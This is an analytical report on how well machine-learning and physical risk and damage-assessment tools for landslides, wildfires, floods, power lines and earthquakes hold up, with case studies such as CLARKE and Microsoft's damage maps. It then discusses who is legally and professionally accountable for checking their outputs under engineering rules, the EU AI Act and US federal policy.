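An agency that relied on the ROC-AUC could have chosen the fourth model, which put only about one in eight new landslides in the top classes. Qadri and Ceccato attribute this to the small amount of training data, which seems likely. But the percentages alone don't prove that the second model is the best, because a model that puts more land in the top classes can include more landslides. A fair comparison would count the new landslides in an equal area for each model, such as its worst-rated 10% of the region.

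### Wildfire and flood scores for single properties

Companies sell two main kinds of wildfire score for homes. One kind comes from physical models, such as First Street's, which simulate many fires across a map of vegetation, terrain and weather, then count how often each property burns. The other comes from machine-learning models, such as ZestyAI's Z-FIRE, which are trained on past losses and use features visible from above, such as the roof and the trees around the house.

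Inspectors can check many of these features in a few minutes. They can also find things an aerial image doesn't show, such as a coarse vent screen that would let embers into the attic, or dry leaves in a gutter and firewood under a deck that embers could ignite. If an owner clears the ground around the house in May, a score based on last summer's image will still include the old vegetation. The most useful check is to enter the corrected details and see whether the score changes. If it stays the same whatever the owner does, it mainly measures the hazard at that address rather than how easily the house would catch fire.

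Later losses are hard to interpret. First Street says its maps had put more than 90% of the homes that burned in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 in its two highest risk classes. That is a high sensitivity, but evaluating the maps also requires knowing how many homes that didn't burn were in those classes. If 90% of all homes in the surrounding district were in them, a random selection of homes would have matched the result. Fire also spreads between houses, so a well-protected house may burn because the one next door did. Its loss would then be weak evidence against a low risk score based only on the house's own features.

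Even detailed physical simulations of flooding can disagree about which homes are at risk. Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) compared First Street's flood data for Los Angeles with their own model, which represents the city's drainage in more detail. They calculated only about a one-in-four chance that the two would agree on which properties were at risk. Switching models could easily reverse the result for a home there, so its owner should not put much trust in a single score. The comparison does not show which model was right.

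When flood models disagree about a street, a site visit can help explain why. Surveyors can measure the height of the ground floor and check whether a storm drain exists, how large it is and whether it is blocked. If one model has left out a working drain, its result for that street is probably too high. Later floods also test the scores, but a moderate flood is weak evidence about a score for a much larger storm. Insurance claims are an incomplete record of the damage, since many flooded households have no flood cover.

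### Power lines and the fires they might start

Electricity companies use risk scores to decide which lines to inspect, bury or clear of trees first. PG&E, whose equipment started California's deadliest wildfire, in 2018, uses machine-learned models to estimate how likely each stretch of line is to start a fire, and physical simulations to estimate how far that fire would spread. The two estimates need separate tests. A company may record enough small ignitions to check the first, but the catastrophic fires that dominate the second are too rare to compare with the scores line by line.

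PG&E had the consultancy E3 review the 2021 version of its model. Outside reviewers can examine the data, the assumptions and how the parts fit together, and they may find errors that the company's own staff have stopped noticing. Such a review assesses whether the model makes sense, but it can't replace a comparison with later faults and fires. To make that comparison, the company would have to keep each year's ranking unchanged and count how many of the next year's ignitions occurred on the worst-rated lines. If the worst-rated 20% of line miles had 45 of 100 ignitions, that would be 2.25 times the 20 expected by chance.

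Clearing trees along the worst-rated power lines reduces ignitions there, which can make a good risk ranking look poor. Shutting off power in a windstorm removes even more of the evidence, because a line without current can't start a fire. However, crews patrol those lines before the power company restores service, and they record broken equipment and branches on the wires, which show where a fire could have started. If the crews record this damage the same way on every line, the company can compare it with the earlier scores.

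## What happened when the tools were used in real responses

During a response, images may arrive late or at the wrong resolution, and someone has to decide within hours whether a damage map is good enough to hand over. Researchers who have taken part in responses describe in some detail how they made and checked their maps, often including who did the checking. They have recorded far less about the decisions that followed, so we can seldom tell whether a map helped.

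### CLARKE at Hurricanes Debby and Helene

CLARKE, developed at Texas A&M University, assesses damage in drone images. Its first model scored a macro F1 of 0.554 on disasters it had not been trained on. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 CLARKE became the first known system of its kind to supply damage assessments to emergency managers during a disaster. A Florida State University team flew the drones for the state, and the Texas researchers ran the model remotely. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing, 222 after Hurricane Debby and 193 after Hurricane Helene. The researchers inspected every output by hand before delivering any.

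Computing caused little of the delay. Images took about a day to reach the researchers because the field teams had more urgent work and had to send gigabytes of data over weak connections. In one case during Helene, someone carried the finished image map to the emergency managers, and the researchers could not run the model until the drone teams had left.

To send an image of Dekle Beach faster, the field team reduced its resolution to about 25 cm per pixel, compared with 2 to 5 cm in most drone images. The researchers checked the model's output for this image manually, judged it invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution version, its output changed for 82.6% of the buildings, so the manual check had stopped a bad map from being released. The total of 415 appears to include the Dekle Beach buildings, so emergency managers probably received results for fewer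 than that.

The building footprints at Dekle Beach were also misaligned. The researchers corrected 46 of them by hand, ran the model with both the original and corrected footprints, and found that 39.1% of the labels differed. This test measured how often labels changed, not how often they became wrong, although a later paper by Manzini and colleagues describes the result as a loss of performance of "at least 39.1%". The percentage matches 18 of 46 buildings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 54%. On the model's benchmark, misaligned footprints lowered macro F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524.

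Even so, a manager should worry if moving the outlines changes two labels in five, because whenever a label changes, at least one of the old and new labels must be wrong. The researchers could correct 46 outlines by hand, but correcting a whole city's would take far longer.

CLARKE also did poorly on aircraft images of Pennsylvania, where the remnants of Debby had caused flooding. The researchers think the most likely reason is that its training data contained no mountainous areas.

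The researchers did not compare the delivered results with ground inspections, so nobody knows how accurate those results were. They also had not yet measured whether CLARKE led to faster or better decisions.

### The May 2026 exercise

On 19 May 2026, Florida State University ran a training exercise for drone teams from Florida and Missouri. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26 Exercise* that a newer version of CLARKE had a micro F1 of 0.834 on nine image maps showing 320 buildings. Micro F1 equals overall accuracy when every building gets exactly one class, so CLARKE classified about 267 buildings correctly.

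Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. Labelling every building "no damage" would have been correct for 289 of them (90%), 22 more than CLARKE labelled correctly.

CLARKE made about 53 errors. At least 22 of these must have been on undamaged buildings, which it graded as damaged or left unclassified. The other 31 errors could include every damaged building or none of them, so the published score puts no useful limit on CLARKE's sensitivity. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was not a realistic test of the model, but they call its building assessment "mature". That is too strong, because a tool that graded every building as undamaged would have made fewer errors.

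They also conclude that CLARKE should work well in unfamiliar places, because it showed no obvious failure on the 117 buildings in Missouri. That is encouraging about false alarms, but the area was mostly undamaged, so we can't tell from this test whether CLARKE would recognise a wrecked house there.

The researchers, who have long experience of labelling such images, made the reference labels themselves, and one of them also ran the model. Labels from someone outside the project who had not seen CLARKE's output would have been stronger evidence.

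The exercise was more useful for finding faults. Every image map in CLARKE's training data contained damage, but a real response will produce some maps without any. Long shadows in early morning and late afternoon images seemed to cause errors, and the model failed to classify a long factory building with no obvious damage. One apartment complex had a single footprint for all its buildings, so any model could have given it only one result.

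CLARKE greatly overestimated road damage. It labelled 35.3% of the 50.5 km tested as damaged (about 18 km), compared with about 5% (2.5 km) in the researchers' own assessment. Even if CLARKE had found every damaged stretch, at most about 14% of the length it flagged would really have been damaged.

The model's worst result was on a map with only 250 metres of road, where it marked nearly 80% of the length as totally damaged. One urban map accounted for about 11 of the 18 km. The main cause seems to have been road lines that didn't match the images. For example, the line for a road with a central strip can run over grass or trees, which the model treats as a damaged surface. Shadows and dark tar also caused errors.

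In a hurricane, results like these could send ambulances and supply trucks on long detours around open roads. The researchers noticed the fault on an ordinary day in May, when no rescue depended on the road tool, and concluded that the tool wasn't ready for use.

### The person who reviews the map

In the workflow the exercise taught, a drone team sends its image map to a data manager, who runs CLARKE, looks for errors and uploads the result to a shared store. Emergency managers then download it. These three groups rarely talk to each other. The data manager doesn't know what decision the map will support, and the emergency managers expect it to be correct.

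Practitioners may not ask how a model was evaluated, either. After the 2024 hurricanes, the Texas researchers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies and got only one question about how they evaluated theirs. The practitioners mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing procedures. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said "maybe" and one said no.

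This lack of interest is easier to understand when the accuracy figure is a macro F1 of 0.554, from which an emergency manager can learn almost nothing about how many crews will make a wasted trip. Manzini and colleagues accept that the field needs measures closer to what practitioners care about. Until it has them, the data manager may be the only person in the process who thinks about errors. Manzini and colleagues want that person to be skilled in machine learning, and they warn that supplying results without such oversight might amount to negligent misrepresentation.

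The file format also affects who can spot a mistake. During Debby, emergency managers had trouble with the mapping files, and the one specialist who could help was soon overloaded, so the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. These are much easier to use, but they show only an address and a damage class. Someone looking at coloured footprints over a photograph can see when an outline lies across a lawn.

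Reviewers look at the same image that the model analyzed, so they can notice a misplaced footprint or a shadow but not a cracked column under an intact roof. Large assessments also take too long to review. At ten seconds per building, checking CLARKE's 415 results would take a little over an hour. Checking the 72,000 buildings that Microsoft's lab assessed in Venezuela would take 200 hours, and the first search and rescue decisions would be made long before then.

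### How Microsoft's lab checks its maps

For larger numbers of buildings, Microsoft's AI for Good lab checks a sample. An analyst selects some buildings from the map and labels them by looking at the satellite image. HASTE, the lab's mapping platform, then calculates precision and sensitivity from those labels. The lab has supported responses to 31 disasters since early 2023, and its maps have gone to the American Red Cross, the World Food Programme and several United Nations bodies. Robinson and colleagues say little about what these organisations did with them.

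The lab designed HASTE so that relief organisations could run it without machine-learning engineers. With its newer method, an analyst labels a few buildings by clicking on them, and a small model in the web browser scores the rest within seconds. Training can start after three buildings are labelled. This makes maps easier to produce, but the same person may choose the examples, judge the result and label the validation sample. If that analyst mistakes blue tarpaulins for intact roofs, the model will probably learn the mistake, which will then count as correct in the validation.

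#### Lahaina

After the August 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, a satellite image became available to the lab at 9 a.m. Pacific time, and the lab delivered a map by 1 p.m. The map showed 1,700 damaged buildings, at least 1,200 of them destroyed. The lab reports an accuracy of about 97%, a sensitivity of 99% and a precision of 96%.

These figures almost certainly measure agreement with a person reading the image. Robinson and colleagues say their validation figures do so except where field records exist, as they do for Rolling Fork, and they mention no field records for Lahaina. Relying on images matters less for a fire than for an earthquake, because a house that has burnt to the ground is easy to recognise from above.

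The three Lahaina percentages imply that roughly 60% of the checked buildings were damaged, although rounding makes this uncertain. A tool that gave every building the same answer would therefore have scored far below 97%, so the Lahaina score doesn't have the weakness of the score from the CURSE exercise.

#### Hurricane Melissa

After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the lab mapped four areas and published validation results for three of them.

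| Area | Images | Sensitivity | Precision | Footprints hidden by cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black River** | Satellite | 96% | 82% | 65,000 of 110,000 |
| **Montego Bay** | Satellite | 86% | 71% | 17,000 of 61,000 |
| **St Elizabeth** | Aircraft | 76% | 91% | Not reported |

Black River has the highest sensitivity (96%), but that figure covers only the 41% of its buildings that were visible to the satellite. If buildings under the cloud were damaged at the same rate as the others, the map identified about 39% of all damaged buildings there (96% × 41%). The same calculation for Montego Bay gives about 62%, so a relief agency would probably have found more of the damage with that map, despite its lower sensitivity.

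The lab estimated that Black River had 31,000 damaged buildings, or 62% of those large enough to assess. That implies about 50,000 large buildings, but only 45,000 footprints of any size were free of cloud, so the estimate must include buildings hidden by cloud. It may still be about right, but if the cloud covered areas with more or less damage than average, the published confidence interval is too narrow.

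Sensitivity was lowest in St Elizabeth, which is surprising because the images there came from an aircraft and were probably sharper. The model may have done worse there, or the validation may have been stricter because people can see more damage in a sharper image. We can't tell which without site visits.

#### Cyclone Gezani

The lab made two maps of Toamasina, Madagascar, after Cyclone Gezani. The February 2026 map had a sensitivity of 97% and a precision of 79%, and the March map had a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of 87%. These figures give an idea of how many buildings would have changed from damaged to undamaged from one map to the next even without any repairs.

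Of every 100 buildings flagged in February, about 79 were damaged and 21 were false alarms. If nobody repaired anything, the March map would miss about 13 of the 79 damaged buildings and correctly clear about 19 of the 21 false alarms, so about 32 of the 100 would wrongly appear to have recovered. The real number would be lower if both maps tended to make the same mistakes, but a donor who used them to measure reconstruction could still greatly overestimate it.

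#### Venezuela

Robinson and colleagues do not report sensitivity or precision for the Venezuelan coast, where the lab flagged 8,400 buildings after the earthquakes of June 2026. They combined five overlapping satellite scenes and recorded where these produced conflicting results for a building, which gives inspectors a useful list of doubtful cases. But damage that is invisible from above can be missed in every scene, so consistent results can still be wrong.

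The technology news site Enter.co reports that Microsoft also compared the map with damage reports from residents, but it doesn't give the result. Residents' reports can show how much of the reported damage the map missed, including cracked stairs and broken columns that satellites can't see. They are much weaker evidence about false alarms, because few people would report that their house is fine, and there may be few reports from places without electricity or a phone signal.

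Without validation, the number of damaged buildings the Venezuelan map missed is very uncertain. If the map was as good as the one for Black River, it missed about 300. If it performed like Microsoft's map of Turkish health facilities, which found only 43% of the damaged ones, it missed about 6,600. These comparisons aren't forecasts, but both are compatible with the 8,400 damaged buildings the map shows, and an official can't tell from the map which is closer to the truth.

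### Lake Charles, where people misread the images

In the clearest case of harm, repairable houses in Lake Charles were demolished after Hurricane Laura in August 2020. People, not software, had misjudged the damage, working from drone images instead of visiting the buildings. Manzini and colleagues do not say how many houses were demolished.

Remote inspection was common at the time because of the COVID-19 pandemic. FEMA told Louisiana residents in *New Process* (2020), a notice from early September, that remote inspections of their homes would be "comparable to traditional, in-person inspections". People who reported minimal damage and said they could live at home would not automatically get an inspection of any kind. That saved time, but some families who had overlooked serious damage might not have heard from an inspector.

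The US Army Corps of Engineers used satellite and aircraft images to decide who could have a temporary plastic roof. According to the U.S. Army's *Blue Roof recipients witness USACE innovation*, an evaluator would check the roof in person if the imagery was unclear. This rule is sensible for doubtful cases, but it doesn't help when an assessor confidently misreads a clear image, because nobody sees a reason to visit. Both of these programmes decided who would get help, not which houses to demolish.

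The National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) reports that local officials intended to stop using virtual inspections of homes and buildings. They blamed "inadequate and inaccurate remote inspections" for extra costs and delays. Their response is understandable but goes further than the evidence requires. Remote images could still help officials decide where to send inspectors first, as long as someone visits a house before its owner or the city tears it down.

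Lake Charles is an exception to the usual rule that false alarms do less harm than missed damage. A false alarm there could lead to the demolition of a repairable house, which can't be undone and destroys most of the evidence that the assessment was wrong. The probability of irreparable damage should therefore be very high before anyone approves a demolition.

### One Concern in Seattle

One Concern, a Californian company, sold cities a platform for estimating earthquake damage block by block within minutes, and claimed it was at least 85% accurate. In August 2019, Sheri Fink reported in the *New York Times* that an emergency official in Seattle had noticed that a simulated earthquake on the platform showed no damage estimate for a large Costco store. The software relied largely on residential census data, so it left out many commercial areas.

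The official could find this fault without understanding the algorithm because he knew that hundreds of people might be in the store in the middle of the day, whereas a census records where people live. He found it in a simulation, when there was time to ask the company about it. In the first hour after a real earthquake, a dispatcher might easily have taken the grey area to mean that nothing was wrong there.

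An accuracy figure would not have revealed the omission, because such figures cover only the places for which a tool gives a result. Fink also reported that the company had kept outside experts from reviewing its methods, so finding the omission depended too much on a customer noticing it by chance.

### When residents use a tool without an engineer

In all these cases, an official or a relief organisation stood between the tool and the people at risk. A photograph-based app that residents use themselves, such as the Taiwanese one from 2026, can remove that intermediary. After an earthquake, a resident could take photographs, get a reassuring result and go back indoors within minutes.

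Unlike satellites and drones, residents can photograph columns, stairs and cracks inside the building. But they choose what to photograph, and without an inspector's training in where to look, they may not know that a diagonal crack in a basement column matters more than a fallen ceiling. They may also want to go home so badly that they stop looking once the app gives a good result.

Suppose 100 households in unsafe buildings use an app with a sensitivity of 80%. The app wrongly clears 20 of them. If an engineer still visits every building, those 20 households are at risk only until the visit, and the app helps if it moves the other 80 to the front of the queue. If a clear result cancels the visit, the 20 households may stay in danger until their building fails or someone notices the damage.

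The safest design would therefore let the app move a building up the inspection queue but never remove one from it. When the app finds no damage, it could display "no damage found in these photographs", with a warning that the building may still be unsafe. Some people would probably still read this as permission to stay. A trial could measure how many by showing residents the result and then asking what they plan to do.

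### Errors found in time and errors found too late

The cases differ most in when someone noticed the error.

| Error | How it came to light | When |
|---|---|---|
| CLARKE's invalid results for Dekle Beach | The researchers reviewed the output | Before delivery |
| CLARKE's false road damage | The researchers looked at the images themselves | During an exercise |
| One Concern's missing commercial areas | An official knew what was there | During a simulation |
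| Damaged Turkish health facilities shown as undamaged | Outside researchers checked the maps | More than two years after the earthquakes |
| Repairable houses condemned in Lake Charles | The demolitions had already taken place | Too late to save the houses |

The three errors found in time each affected a whole image, a road network or a large part of a city, so a competent person could notice them by looking at the map for a few minutes. None of these checks is known to have found a single unsafe building that a tool had wrongly cleared. This is unsurprising, because such a building looks the same as its safe neighbours on the map, and often in the image too.

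Field inspection can find these buildings, but in the published cases, including Rolling Fork, it came after the map had gone out.

Checking a small random sample could be much faster. In Venezuela, the map marked about 60,600 buildings as undamaged. If it was as good as the Black River map, inspectors who visited 50 of those buildings at random would most likely find none damaged. If it was as poor as the Turkish map, they would expect to find five damaged, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.3%. At 20 minutes per visit, two inspectors splitting the work would need a little over eight hours each, plus travel. Within a day or two, the visits could show that an official should not rely on the map to send people home, though they could not prove that the buildings marked as undamaged were safe.

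## Who is accountable for checking the assessment

Several organisations usually handle an assessment before anyone acts on it, and most rules cover only one of them. A licensing board, for example, can discipline an engineer but not a software company, which may be covered by an AI law that does not apply to the engineer. An assessment that wrongly rates a building as safe can therefore pass through every organisation without anyone having a clear duty to find the error.

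### How one false clear reaches the residents

Suppose an earthquake cracks the ground-floor columns of a six-storey apartment block but leaves its roof intact. A software company makes a damage map from a satellite image and marks the block as undamaged. The city's emergency office has too few inspectors, so it takes every building marked as undamaged off its inspection list for the first two weeks. An engineer under contract looks over the map for an afternoon and signs a memo approving its use. The building department then announces that people may return to these buildings. A week later, an aftershock brings down the block's ground floor.

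| | What it knew | What it could have checked | Its duty now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers of the image and building outlines** | When the satellite took the image and how old the outlines were | Whether the outlines lined up with the image | Mostly what the contract promises |
| **Software company** | How the model had done in earlier disasters | Its results against ground inspections of similar buildings | Contract and general liability law, plus AI law in some cases |
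| **Emergency office** | How many inspectors it had and how it would use the map | A random sample of cleared buildings | Its general legal duties, plus AI rules for some agencies |
| **Reviewing engineer** | That cracked columns don't show from above | The block itself, given time and permission | Professional rules, enforced by a licensing board |
| **Building department** | That residents would take the announcement as permission | Whether anyone had visited the block | The law on dangerous buildings |

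An insurer that uses a risk score is in much the same position as the emergency office, because it chooses the score and the cut-off and can send someone to inspect the house.

The software company can answer for the tool's general accuracy. If it promises that the tool finds 80% of unsafe buildings, a test on several hundred buildings can show whether that is true. But a tool that meets that standard will still clear 200 of every 1,000 unsafe buildings, and the apartment block may be one of them. The city made a separate mistake when it decided to let people back into the block without a visit.

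The company may also have been unable to test its map against ground inspections, because agencies often can't share inspectors' records, as Manzini and colleagues point out. A city that wants a properly tested tool may have to give developers access to its own inspection records.

### What an engineer's signature means

In American licensing rules, "responsible charge" means a licensed engineer's duty to direct the work and answer for it personally. Under North Carolina's rule, which NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) summarises for the state's transportation engineers, the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, including the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress. The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

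*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), applies this duty to AI. A hypothetical engineer has lost the mentor who used to review his drafts. He uses AI to write a report on groundwater contamination and to draw up plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. He checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

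NSPE's ethics board accepted how the engineer had checked the report but criticised him for uploading the client's private information and omitting citations. It also found that he had not kept responsible charge of the plans. The opinion is advice on ethics, but a state licensing board can act on a similar failure.

The case is harder to apply to a damage map. According to NSPE, an engineer who reviews documents after someone else has prepared them, and had no part in developing them, is not in responsible charge. The engineer in the apartment example did only that kind of review, and spending much longer on it would not have amounted to responsible charge. But the board accepted a careful check of a report that AI had drafted, because the engineer had supplied the material and directed the work. An engineer who helped decide what the map was for, where to set the threshold and which buildings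 to visit would have a much better claim to responsible charge of how the city used the map.

North Carolina's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is stricter. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), it expects engineers to be able to reproduce an AI program's output independently. An engineer can do that for one apartment block by visiting it, but 20-minute visits to all 72,000 buildings on Microsoft's map in Venezuela would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. The Board may only mean that the engineer must know how to do the work, but someone who has never tried it on any of the buildings can't know whether the results would match. An engineer can therefore reasonably take responsible charge of a decision about one structure, but hardly of every result on a large map.

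North Carolina has also widened responsible charge to cover people the engineer doesn't employ, as NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed* explains. In principle, an engineer could now take responsible charge of work at an outside software company, but would need the power to change or reject that work during its development. Few buyers of a finished product have that power.

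Canadian regulators deal with scoring tools more directly. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) distinguishes an output that someone can check from one that leads to a decision before full verification is possible. Its example of the second is "assigning an assessment score for a large data set". Ontario's regulator has adopted the advisory as a guideline. The advisory says that where safety is at risk, engineers should not rely on an AI output unless they understand the reasoning behind it. If a risk assessment finds that the work is high-risk, a separate engineer must review it independently. The advisory covers engineers who use other companies' tools, not those who develop them.

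PEGNL, the engineering and geoscience regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, classes geohazard assessment as a high-risk use of AI, which would include landslide scores. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires safeguards for such work, such as mandatory professional review or manual checks. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. If they can't inspect its internal logic, they must review its output more closely. Blaming the software is no defence in a disciplinary case. PEGNL can discipline only its members and the firms that hold its permits, and it leaves legal liability to the courts.

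The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) similarly holds in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI "cannot be held accountable", so the civil engineer must keep responsibility for protecting the public. Engineers therefore can't blame the software, but the policy doesn't specify how much time or information they need before accepting that responsibility. According to an ASCE article (2025), relying too much on AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence. A structural engineer may understand columns well but know almost nothing about how a model's errors cluster, so reviewing a damage map properly may take two people.

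The rules also differ on disclosure. PEGNL requires engineers to tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders when AI has materially influenced their work. Engineers and Geoscientists BC had no explicit disclosure requirement in 2024. NSPE favours openness but found no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it. In the apartment example, the client already knew about the AI, but the residents needed to know that nobody had visited their building.

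### Damage maps and bridge scores under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because the Act lists its intended use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

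Two entries on the list, Annex III, could apply to natural hazard tools. One covers critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it as AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The other covers AI intended to dispatch emergency first responders, such as firefighters and medical teams, or to decide who gets help first. Applying the Act's wording to these tools gives the following probable results.

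| Tool and intended use | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Damage map that decides where search and rescue teams go first | Probably, as a tool that sets priorities for first responders |
| Damage map that decides which buildings engineers inspect | Unclear, because building inspectors may not count as first responders |
| Damage map that decides which residents may go home | No category clearly fits |
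| Bridge score that closes a road automatically | Probably, as a safety component in road traffic |
| Bridge score that sets the order of next year's inspections | Probably not |
| Earthquake score for an apartment block | Probably not |
| Wildfire or flood score that sets the price of home insurance | Probably not, because the insurance entry covers only life and health |

The third row is the most worrying because a wrong result there can send a family back into a building with cracked columns, yet the wording fits that use less well than it fits dispatching rescue teams. A separate entry on benefits might apply if a public authority used the same map to decide who was entitled to essential public assistance.

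The bridge results depend on the meaning of "safety component". The introduction to the Act describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as water-pressure monitoring. A score used to close a road fits that description, but one that only moves a bridge up the inspection list fits it less well, even though a wrong score could delay the inspection that would have found a fatal crack. A court could still treat the second kind of score as a safety component, but the Commission seems unlikely to encourage that reading. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems*, an analysis by an Irish law firm, reports that the Commission has resisted pressure to read the high-risk categories broadly.

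Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes a filter that excludes some tools on the list from the high-risk class under strict conditions. One ground for exclusion in the Act is that the tool only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A developer could argue that a map only helps a dispatcher prepare, but that argument is much weaker if teams never search the buildings marked as clear on the map. According to the law firm Freshfields, developers who decide that their listed tool is not high-risk must still register it.

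A city that uses an ordinary planning map to dispatch rescue teams can take on the legal duties of a provider, even if the developer stated a different purpose for the map. Under the Act, a provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

Those duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy. The original Act set that later deadline for systems already in use when the high-risk rules began, so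 a city with an older tool could have nearly three more years to comply.

Once the duties apply, providers will have to state a high-risk tool's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can override it. An organisation that uses the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement would have helped the engineer in the apartment example, who had only an afternoon and lacked the authority to send inspectors, but only if the law covered the map.

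### Federal agencies in the United States

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services, dams and power grids, but they can document why a particular tool is not.

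The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. Agencies must test a tool before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who use it and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

If a federal agency used a damage map to decide which homes not to inspect, the map would probably be high-impact, because it would be the main basis for a safety decision about those homes. The case for calling it high-impact would be weaker if the agency visited every home and used the map only to choose the order. Even then, for a family living under a damaged roof, a delay of several weeks could matter as much as a refusal to inspect.

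An agency's chief AI officer can grant a written waiver from a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. After an earthquake, the agency may have good reasons to use a map before anyone has tested it locally. The waiver should have an end date, so that permission meant for the first 48 hours does not let the agency rely on the untested map for months.

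The memorandum does not bind private insurers, or cities and states using their own tools. A city that uses a company's free map to send residents home is outside these rules, even if a federal agency using the same map would have to test it.

### The right to contest a score

Homeowners have clearer rights against some insurers. Colorado's House Bill 25-1182, passed in 2025, requires insurers that use wildfire or catastrophe models for homes to tell policyholders how the model scored or classified their property, explain the result and allow an appeal. Insurers must also account for work that reduces the risk, such as clearing vegetation, either in the model or through discounts. California adopted similar rules on wildfire scores in 2022.

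An appeal works best when the score is based on a wrong fact. If an insurer's data show a wooden roof and the owner has a photograph and a receipt for a metal one, someone can correct the input and recalculate the score. An owner would find it much harder to show that the model gives too much weight to the slope behind the house, because that would take data on many other houses.

Appeals reveal only the scores that are too high. Suppose a model rates 50 homes too high and 50 too low. Owners of the first 50 have a reason to appeal, because their premiums are too high or they can't get insurance. Owners of the other 50 are paying less and probably don't know about the error. If 20 owners appeal successfully, the insurer's records will show 20 scores that were too high and none that were too low. An insurer that adjusted the model on that evidence alone would lower all scores, including those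 that were already too low. A regulator could avoid this by having inspectors visit a random sample of low-rated homes.

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure. Even if a system that scores bridges counted as high-risk, people who drive over a bridge could not use the right to ask why nobody had inspected it. In non-binding guidance, ITU recommends more broadly that affected people be able to contest a model's results and that developers document the model's limitations in terms those people can understand.

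A month is too long for an appeal against a damage assessment. A resident who sees a cracked column needs a number to call and a visit from an inspector within a day or two. The city should also be able to withdraw an "undamaged" result at once, before anyone has proved it wrong.

### What the L'Aquila courts decided

An Italian criminal case dealt with the difference between assessing a risk and reassuring the public. Small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila for months when members of the Major Risks Commission, a scientific body that advises the government, met there on 31 March 2009. They considered a large earthquake unlikely but didn't rule one out. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department, had called the situation favourable because the small shocks were releasing energy. Seismologists do not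 regard repeated small shocks as a sign of safety. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Prosecutors argued that the experts had assessed the risk carelessly and that official reassurance had persuaded some victims to stay indoors that night when they would normally have gone outside after a tremor. In October 2012, the trial court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

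The appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It judged their assessment by the scientific knowledge of the time and held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassurance. It convicted him over only some of the deaths and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the acquittals and his conviction in November 2015.

The final judgments in the L'Aquila case depended on what an official had told the public, although people often describe it as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In the apartment example, the software company reported that its model had found no damage in an image, and the building department used that finding to give residents permission to go home. If the company had been honest about the map's limits, the department would bear more of the blame under the L'Aquila reasoning.

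The comparison is limited because the case was about criminal guilt in one country, not software or compensation, and the acquittals don't protect an expert who makes a careless assessment. There is also a serious argument that experts who know an official is misusing their work should correct him. Manzini and colleagues similarly argue that emergency managers form their own expectations of a damage-mapping tool's accuracy, and that developers who never correct those expectations may be legally liable for the resulting harm. A company that sees a city use "no damage detected" as a re-entry permit should therefore object in writing.

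### Who should answer

Engineers are an obvious choice to be accountable for checking the assessment. They know what a cracked column means, the public can identify the person who signed, and a board can take away that person's licence. Making one person accountable also discourages careless approval. But the signature is worth very little if the engineer has no time to check. An engineer with one eight-hour day to review 9,030 cleared buildings has about three seconds for each. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

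An engineer who can't inspect the model can still measure how often it is wrong by visiting a sample of the sites it assessed. Engineers also object to this lack of access, but it matters less than it may seem, because even the model's full code would not reveal the cracked columns. The engineer does need the individual scores, the test results and a list of the conditions in which the tool has failed, and should decline to sign if the company refuses to provide them.

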